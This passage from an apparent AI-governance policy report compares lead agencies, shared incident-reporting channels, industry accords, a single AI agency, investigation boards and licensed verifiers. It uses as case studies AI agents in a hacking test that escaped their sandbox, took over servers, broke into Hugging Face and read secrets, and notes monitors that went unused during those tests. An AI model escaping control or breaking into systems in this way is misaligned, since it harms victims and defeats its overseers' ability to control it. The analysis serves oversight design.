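A single contact point only forwards a developer's messages to the other bodies, while a lead agency also coordinates those bodies' work. Much of the industry wanted CAISI to be the lead agency.

The lead agency's most useful tool might be a public list of dangers that names the body testing for each one. Under the June order, the list would name the NSA for hacking and no body for biological weapons. The lead agency would ask the other bodies to take on any danger without a tester, and tell Congress if none agreed. The list and these requests address the problem of each body leaving a danger to another. The list can also reveal dangers that no body has a duty to test for, but filling that gap may take a new law.

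European data protection law shows the advantages and drawbacks of having a lead regulator. A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. For many American technology firms, that country is Ireland. Critics have long complained that cases pile up there. Ireland's investigation of WhatsApp, for example, ran from December 2018 to September 2021.

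The other national authorities had some power in that case because the Irish regulator had to show them its draft decision, which proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Several objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, required Ireland to reconsider. The final fine was €225 million. The process corrected the Irish regulator's leniency, but it did little to make a slow lead regulator act sooner.

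A lead-agency arrangement for AI should let another agency act if the lead agency has not answered an urgent warning within a fixed time. Other agencies should also keep their own contacts with developers. If everything passes through the lead agency, a mistake there becomes a common-cause failure, and the other agencies may become less vigilant because someone else is in charge.

### One form and one channel

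In December 2026, a developer could report the same escaped agent to several federal bodies and to California, under different definitions and deadlines. A shared channel would work roughly as follows.

1. The developer files a short first report within a fixed time and marks whatever it does not yet know.
2. The channel sends the report at once to every body with a claim to the matter, and to the owner of any affected system.
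3. A duty officer at each body confirms receipt and repeats back what the developer needs from it.
4. The developer sends corrections through the same channel until the recipients close the case.

This addresses notices that arrive late or go to the wrong recipient. Step 3 borrows from I-PASS, a handoff programme used in hospitals. If victims could also file reports, the channel might combine information from different reports. While investigating the July attack, Hugging Face found the name of a server that agents had taken over at OpenAI. A clerk with a report from each company could have matched them, but only if OpenAI had reported the takeover, which seemed at the time to be an internal matter.

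Cybersecurity regulators have already tried to standardise incident reporting. In 2023 a US federal council counted 45 American rules on cyber incident reporting in force at 22 agencies. It recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms, but could not make the agencies adopt them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incidents that companies must report under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws.

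California may be able to reduce double reporting without waiting for a common federal statute. Its frontier AI law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the federal reporting standard is at least roughly as strict. If the office uses this power, it should still insist on receiving a copy of each report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats California's choices as important for AI governance well beyond the state.

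Narayan makes a more modest proposal, arguing that New York could share confidential frontier safety reports with other states through an existing financial-regulatory platform, without new legislation. New York's AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already exchanges confidential records with its counterparts elsewhere. Part of the motive for sharing the reports is that companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products.

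When a developer filed a report, New York's office would post it on the platform, where authorised officials in other states could read it. State regulators already work this way in finance. Since 2008, for example, they have used a nationwide system to license mortgage companies and their staff.

The proposal's weak point is that a platform for financial regulators leaves out other offices that deal with AI incidents. California's incident reports go to its emergency office, and attorneys general enforce many of the laws that an AI incident might break. Confidentiality rules written for financial records also may not cover AI safety reports. New York could sign agreements with the offices that lack access, but each would take time to negotiate.

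States have some political reason to cooperate. In September, lawmakers who sponsored three state laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But legislators don't run the offices that would exchange reports. A state that received a report would also gain no new power over the developer. At most, its attorney general would learn of an incident early enough to ask questions or issue a subpoena.

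Developers may disclose less through any shared channel if more agencies will read the report. A weakness in Anthropic's guardrails has already led to an export ban. A collection of reports on unrepaired software flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers.

Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential safety reports for the FAA and removed the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Agencies that oversee AI could protect near-miss reports in a similar way. Removing names would work less well, since only a few companies build frontier models and readers could often guess which one had filed a report. Reports of serious break-ins would also need to name the developer so that the victim could contact it.

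### Standing forums

Regulators in a standing forum meet regularly, whether or not there is a crisis. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum has its own chief executive and a yearly work plan, but every decision stays with the regulator that has the legal power to make it.

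Coordination between regulators is mainly useful for finding conflicting instructions before a company receives them. Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people between websites, pleased privacy advocates but threatened rival advertising firms. The UK's competition authority worked on the case with the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, and accepted binding commitments from Google in 2022. Google later dropped the plan, so the commitments were never fully tested.

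In 2024 the forum also opened a one-year pilot service for companies whose questions about AI or digital products fell under more than one of its members. A company could submit one question and get a joint answer. Such advice helps a firm that wants to comply, but it does less about a firm that hasn't noticed a problem, as X apparently hadn't when it left Grok out of its risk reports.

There is little evidence of the forum's effects. Its joint statements and answered questions show that the regulators worked together, but not that anyone was safer as a result. In December 2021 the House of Lords' communications and digital committee called for a stronger, statutory body that could resolve conflicts by directing its members, but the government declined. Supporters of the voluntary design can reply that regulators speak more freely to a body that cannot overrule them, and that a phone call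 between people who know each other is often faster than a formal request.

For frontier models, the forum's membership matters more than its legal status. The AI Security Institute, which tests the models, is not one of the four members. The institute's international network, launched in 2024, includes testing bodies from the United States, the EU and Australia and has run joint tests. A standing emergency call among those bodies and the main developers would have given Anthropic an obvious way to warn the institute in July, if Anthropic had recognised that the institute needed to know.

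### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign.

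The agreement calls for four layers of control at each company. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates for the work in early December.

| Layer | What the company must do | Date agreed in December |
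|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep models from hacking in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
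| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

No layer sends a report to a public authority. The auditor's findings go no further than the board committee, so a regulator would learn of a serious fault only if the company disclosed it voluntarily or another rule required disclosure. The Super Intelligence Force met the companies to agree the dates, and it separately demands incident reports. It could ask for an audit, but the four layers give it no right to one.

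Direct reporting to the board could still fix a weakness at OpenAI, where executives brief the board's safety committee and could filter out bad news. Under the agreement, the teams that run the controls and the outside auditor also report to the committee. A worried auditor could then go directly to people who can overrule the chief executive. This addresses late notice. It also addresses the problem of an evaluator that knows about a danger but cannot act, since some board committees can halt a release.

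An audit of whether controls are "operating as intended" depends on what the company intended. OpenAI's monitors might have passed such an audit before July, even though the company was not using them on the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could object that the first layer requires controls against unintended hacking, but its text refers to training and deployment, and a company could argue that a test is neither. The standards due in January could settle this by requiring live monitoring of every hacking test.

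Supporters see the agreement as a first step. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared it with the financial controls used by large corporations, as IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

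Critics focus on enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump himself called the agreement "morally binding" and self-regulating. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the agreement, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

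Pichai's comparison with financial controls supports the critics. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and investors can read the auditors' opinions. The AI agreement has no equivalent inspector. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls this part of a "giant loophole". Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is still good because each developer hires its own auditor.

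The strongest defence is that the realistic alternative in late 2026 may have been no federal standard at all. Duball also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers earlier legislative proposals obsolete and agreement in Congress elusive. A public promise can also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can pursue companies that deceive customers about what they do, although Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The companies could make the promise much stronger by agreeing to report each audit's main findings, and any serious fault still unrepaired after 30 days, to a named public office.

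### The Medicare notification, replayed

The Australian case is a fair test of a shared reporting channel because almost every step is dated in the record. Suppose Australia had required developers to report a break-in by an AI agent to a duty desk under the National Cyber Security Coordinator within 72 hours of recording it. The desk would have sent copies of the report to Services Australia and the Signals Directorate immediately, and told the prime minister's office within a day.

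| Stage | Time it took | Time with the channel | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Up to 54 days | None |
| Internal record to notice | At least 29 days | 3 days | At least 26 days |
| Notice sent to notice read | About 36 hours | Under an hour | About 36 hours |
| Notice read to prime minister's office told | About 8 days | Up to 1 day | About 7 days |
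| Total | About 92 days | About 58 days | About 34 days |

The deadline accounts for about three quarters of the time saved, and the named recipient and simultaneous copies account for the rest. Naming a recipient alone would have reduced the total only to about 84 days. The channel would not have shortened the longest stage, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach and so had nothing to report.

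Services Australia could also have closed the hole sooner. If it had still needed four days to confirm the flaw, it would have finished around 19 August instead of 15 September, and the server would have been exposed for 27 fewer days. In September, staff waited for that confirmation before telling the rest of the government, but they would not have had to wait in August.

Whether the channel worked this well would depend on who monitored it and when the deadline started. The 72 hours would have run out on Saturday 15 August, so a named official with an ordinary office inbox might not have read the report until Monday. The deadline would have to start when anyone at the company first had good reason to suspect a break-in. If it started only with a formal record, a developer could gain time by delaying the paperwork. OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August, in which case the stricter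 deadline would have saved more than 34 days.

Because OpenAI reported the break-in as a software flaw, the form should first have the company describe what the agent did, for example whether it ran commands on someone else's computer, and then classify the incident.

A faster report might have contained more mistakes, since OpenAI's first notice was wrong about the credentials even after a month. The form could require the developer to mark exposure of the agency's credentials as "ruled out" or "not yet ruled out", and the agency could replace them unless the developer had chosen "ruled out" and explained how it knew. Replacing them unnecessarily would take some staff time, but that is worthwhile when an intruder may have the old ones.

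## Proposals that move authority to a new or single body

Australian officials would have learned of the Medicare breach weeks earlier through a shared reporting channel, but the channel would not have given any of them the power to stop one of OpenAI's tests. Several American proposals from 2026 would transfer power by creating a single agency for AI, replacing state frontier laws with federal ones, setting up a board to investigate incidents, or licensing private verifiers.

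### One agency for AI

When the US government wanted two Anthropic models off the market, it had to improvise by using export controls. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that each such workaround makes the next problem harder to handle. They want a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and also protect data and competition, because AI companies depend on cloud services, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated.

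A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, pausing the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Each advanced system would then need the department's approval before deployment. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

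The FRONTIER Act is more modest. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the bill has been in committee since July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time.

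Members of Congress disagree about who should hold this power. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a rival bill that would give it to the Department of Homeland Security. In September, Senate negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

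| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, even from an unreleased model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Possible catastrophic harm |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Department of Artificial Intelligence | No approval for deployment |
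| Senate draft | Federal government; details unsettled | Model judged unsafe to release |

The strongest argument for any of these proposals is that a single agency can't say a danger is another agency's job. If no one tests whether models can help with biological weapons, Congress knows which agency to call to a hearing. Authority over internal use would also close the gap for models that a company never releases.

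But the FRONTIER Act sets a high bar for an emergency order, because it defines "catastrophic" as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that repeatedly broke into small companies would probably not meet that threshold, so the agency could penalise its developer for breaching the Act's other duties but could not suspend the model.

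The Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some conflicting instructions, but if the commerce secretary wrongly dismissed a warning, the NSA and Homeland Security could not restrict the model on the same grounds.

A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the bill establishes the under secretary in a single line of definitions but relies on that office for most of the work. The office would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new review. American agencies usually take more than a year to write one major rule. If ten of the roughly 30 people at CAISI left during a reorganisation, Commerce would lose about a third of its specialist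 testers.

### What happened after Homeland Security was formed

The Department of Homeland Security is the best-documented American merger of this kind. The GAO put the department's creation on its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2003, before most of the agencies had joined. The GAO warned that reorganising a large body can take five to seven years, even when the change is simpler than this one.

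In 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) narrowed its concern about the Department of Homeland Security to how the department managed itself, and in 2023 to its information technology and finances. Those two problems were still on GAO's High-Risk List in 2025, 22 years after the merger that created the department. The department did improve, and auditors have accepted its yearly financial statements since 2013. But such audits mostly measure management, so they can't show whether the merger made Americans safer.

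The merger also created new boundaries. Before 2003, the Customs Service employed both the inspectors who found smuggled goods at the border and the investigators who pursued the smugglers. The new department put them in separate agencies. In 2005 its inspector general found that the two agencies coordinated their work poorly and did not share intelligence well.

Congress later reversed part of the reorganisation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency was independent until it joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and in 2005 the department took away its disaster preparedness work. After the failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina that year, Congress returned most of that work to the agency and limited the department's power to take its resources.

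An AI agency should be easier to set up than a department that began with more than 150,000 employees, because it would be far smaller and its staff would have more similar jobs. New internal boundaries are the more relevant risk. If the agency put its testers in one division and the people who read incident reports in another, warnings might not get from one to the other, as happened between teams at OpenAI.

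### What the Grenfell inquiry found

The strongest official support for a single regulator comes from British building safety. In June 2017, a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry concluded in its final report, published in September 2024, that construction regulation had become too complex and fragmented. One government department wrote the building rules, another oversaw the fire services, and a third was responsible for construction products. Local councils and private inspectors checked the buildings. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, answerable to one minister.

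The government agreed in February 2025, but rejected the inquiry's proposal that the regulator test and certify construction products itself. Ministers thought this would create a conflict of interest, because the regulator would also be overseeing that work. An AI agency that both tested models and judged the quality of testing would have the same conflict.

Progress has been slow. Responsibility for fire policy moved to the housing department in April 2025. In December 2025, more than eight years after the fire, the government published its detailed plan for the single regulator as a consultation. In January 2026, as a first step towards that regulator, the Building Safety Regulator, which Parliament had created in 2022 inside the workplace safety agency, became a separate body.

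Giving one body sole authority over a decision can cause long delays. In 2025, the Building Safety Regulator often took more than 30 weeks to approve new high-rise buildings, instead of the intended 12, and developers could not apply to another body. An AI developer with a model waiting for approval would press ministers for exemptions long before 30 weeks had passed.

Fragmentation also explains only part of the disaster. The inquiry found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products burned, and that the department in charge of the building rules had known combustible cladding was dangerous and failed to act. The department had a clear duty and the necessary authority, so merging it with other bodies would have made it easier to blame but would not by itself have led it to act.

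### The case for keeping rivals

A single regulator gives the industry only one body to win over. That would make the Commerce Department an awkward choice, because it also exists to promote American business. The United States has split regulators with such mixed duties before. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the government split up the agency that had sold offshore drilling leases, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs.

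Merging overseers also removes a second chance to catch a danger. In the earlier arithmetic, two independent overseers that each miss 20% of dangerous models together miss only 4%. A single agency would have to miss no more than 4% to match them, which would be hard to achieve through better management. But if the two overseers missed many of the same models, a well-staffed single agency might do better. Merging therefore makes most sense for bodies that already use the same tests and evidence.

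Even a single AI agency would need other agencies for some subjects. Health and agriculture officials control who may work with the most dangerous pathogens, and they would know better than an AI agency whether a model's laboratory advice revealed anything new. Bank examiners would still have to decide whether a bank could safely let a model approve loans. If the loans went bad, the AI agency might blame the bank's use of the model while the examiners blamed the model. The EU similarly separates oversight of models from oversight of the systems built on them, and has had to write procedures for sharing information between the two.

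Having rival oversight bodies is useful only if at least one of them is competent. Five offices with six people each and no legal powers may protect the public less than one office with 30 people and the right to enter the laboratory. The better argument for several bodies supports letting one agency lead on frontier models while the others keep the power to object.

### Federal law in place of state law

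The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a June draft, would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted it to displace fewer state laws and give federal officials more power. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its effect on states, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases.

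The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate how people and companies use AI.

Supporters have a good case for uniform reporting. A model that escapes its sandbox is equally dangerous in New York and California, but the two states set different deadlines for reporting it. A single federal duty would remove that inconsistency and could carry larger penalties. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, while the federal bill would allow up to $1 million per day, so the maximum penalty for a report 30 days late could be 30 times as high.

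The bill also lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and enforce the federal duties, so one set of rules would have several enforcers. If the commerce secretary chose to ignore a breach by a favored company, a state could still sue, but it could not replace a badly written rule with a better one because Congress would have removed its power to do so.

Recent history suggests that this loss could matter. CSIS describes the states as test beds whose results should inform federal law. Illinois enacted its requirement to hire an independent auditor after California and New York passed laws without one. If Congress had frozen state law after California acted, no state would have that requirement today, and the FRONTIER Act's auditing rules would have had no enacted American precedent.

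The changeover could also leave developers without detailed federal requirements for at least six months if state duties lapsed when the president signed the bill. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect. Enforcement is another concern. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* on 2 December that House Democrats wanted new guardrails, while Republicans complained that federal officials weren't enforcing existing laws.

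### A board that investigates incidents

Air-crash investigation offers a different model. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and question witnesses, but it can't regulate anybody. In 1974 Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the department's aviation regulator. People suing an airline for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes from it.

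METR has called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst AI incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. METR and Redwood had only part of this access during their six days at OpenAI, and they had it because OpenAI agreed.

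Congress has at least two proposals for a review board. A July bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create a board with members chosen by CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, along with outside experts, some affiliated with AI developers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*, reported another in November. A board also needs evidence to be preserved until it can investigate, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep model weights and activity records for investigators.

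The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest American precedent, shows why a new body's legal basis matters. President Biden created it by executive order, and it had no power to compel evidence. It still produced a severe report in 2024 on how Chinese hackers had entered Microsoft's systems. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese operation, against American telephone companies. A board established by statute, with fixed terms and its own budget, would be harder to stop mid-investigation.

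An investigation board is the best remedy when no one has combined the information that separate companies hold, because it can compare their logs. It would also end the reliance on companies to investigate themselves. But it would be another body that knows about a danger and cannot act, like the Chemical Safety Board after the explosion in West, Texas. The Department of Transportation must respond to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days. Congress could similarly require AI developers and regulators to respond publicly to the new board's recommendations, with a much shorter deadline for urgent ones.

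It could also interfere with criminal investigations. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Engineers who fear prosecution may refuse to talk to safety investigators, so legislators would have to decide which investigation goes first and what each may share with the other.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

Governments struggle to hire AI specialists, and private verifiers could pay them more. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to retain a licensed verifier only if, over the previous three years, they took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

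This would address two gaps in today's arrangements: embedded assessors have no duty to tell a government what they find, and no official has to consider it. But 72 hours is a long time to allow. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July. A verifier who noticed immediately and took the full 72 hours would have referred the matter on 11 July, the day the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

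California has chosen a voluntary version. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier bill would have created a state commission to set testing standards and procedures for suspending auditors. The law as signed, SB 813, creates no commission. It puts the verifiers under the existing Government Operations Agency from 1 January, according to a sponsor's statement published by the California Senate. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion bill at the same time, creating a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

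Industry leaders prefer to compare such schemes with FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a version for AI in the summer, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, and that a public agency supervises it and must approve much of its work. Without such laws and supervision, a private AI body could enforce only the industry's own standards.

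The main danger is that a verifier will please the company that pays it. The Grenfell Tower inquiry found that private building inspectors had a commercial interest in keeping their customers, and that a body certifying construction products had been too accommodating to manufacturers. The organisation that accredited such certifiers had not corrected this, so accreditation was not enough to prevent the problem.

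Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a better remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private pollution auditors. For some plants, auditors were instead picked at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several aspects of the auditing at once, so they couldn't tell which mattered most.

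The under secretary could do the same for AI by assigning verifiers and paying them from a levy on developers. With only a few qualified organisations and a few very large developers, assignment would be less random than in Gujarat, but a company still could no longer dismiss a verifier that displeased it. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers instead hire their own verifiers, and the GAO reports each year on whether verifiers remain independent. Those reports might reveal a problem only after it had lasted a year or more.

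### The Hugging Face attack, replayed

Suppose that in May 2026 the United States had a single AI agency, and developers had to report any loss of control over a model to it within 24 hours. Suppose it also had an investigation board that could demand records from any developer.

| Handoff | Single agency | Investigation board |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: an OpenAI team sees the message board | Probably hears nothing | Has no case to investigate |
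| 27 June: on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Hears only if near-misses count | Could study the case, but not stop the test |
| 5 to 7 July: staff find the server takeover, then restart the tests | Could delay the restart, with the right power | Could ask questions before the restart |
| 16 to 17 July: Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI contacts it as a customer | Could make every developer check its logs | Could make every developer check its logs |
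| After 21 July: OpenAI admits its part | Can penalise OpenAI and change the rules | Can establish who knew what, and warn other testers |

Neither body would have helped in May, because OpenAI's staff had not recognised the message board as something to report. An agency inspector working inside the company might have seen it, but so might an embedded assessor.

The agency's best opportunity to intervene was before testing restarted. Responders found the agents' administrator accounts on Sunday 5 July. The FRONTIER Act counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, so a report would have been due on Monday, the day before testing resumed. But the commerce secretary probably could not have suspended the tests, because the takeover of one server hardly threatened 50 lives or $1 billion. The agency would have needed a more limited power, such as the right to delay a restart for five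 working days while the developer explained in writing why its agents had behaved as they did.

That hold would have lasted until 13 July. The delay would have helped only if the question reached the team that had seen the message board in May, since the people leading OpenAI's response didn't know about it. If the agency had accepted the explanation that OpenAI had repaired the server, the attack might have happened a week later.

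At the next handoff, either body could have made the connection that the two companies missed. Only a few developers had models capable of such an attack, so officials could have asked all of them on 17 July to search their tests for any contact with Hugging Face. OpenAI might then have found its agents before they read 956 of its own secrets on 19 July. A shared reporting channel could have passed on the same question without a single agency, but a developer could have ignored it, whereas a legal demand with a deadline would have been hard to put off.

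The board would have been most useful after the attack. It could have read the internal messages, which were outside METR and Redwood's terms, and asked who approved the restart. A full air-crash investigation commonly takes a year or more, and by then OpenAI would have replaced the models involved. The board would therefore also have had to issue urgent warnings within days. Agents in a British government test began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's admission. A notice on 22 July telling everyone who ran hacking tests to watch them live would have arrived in time, though an American board could only have asked the British testers to follow it.
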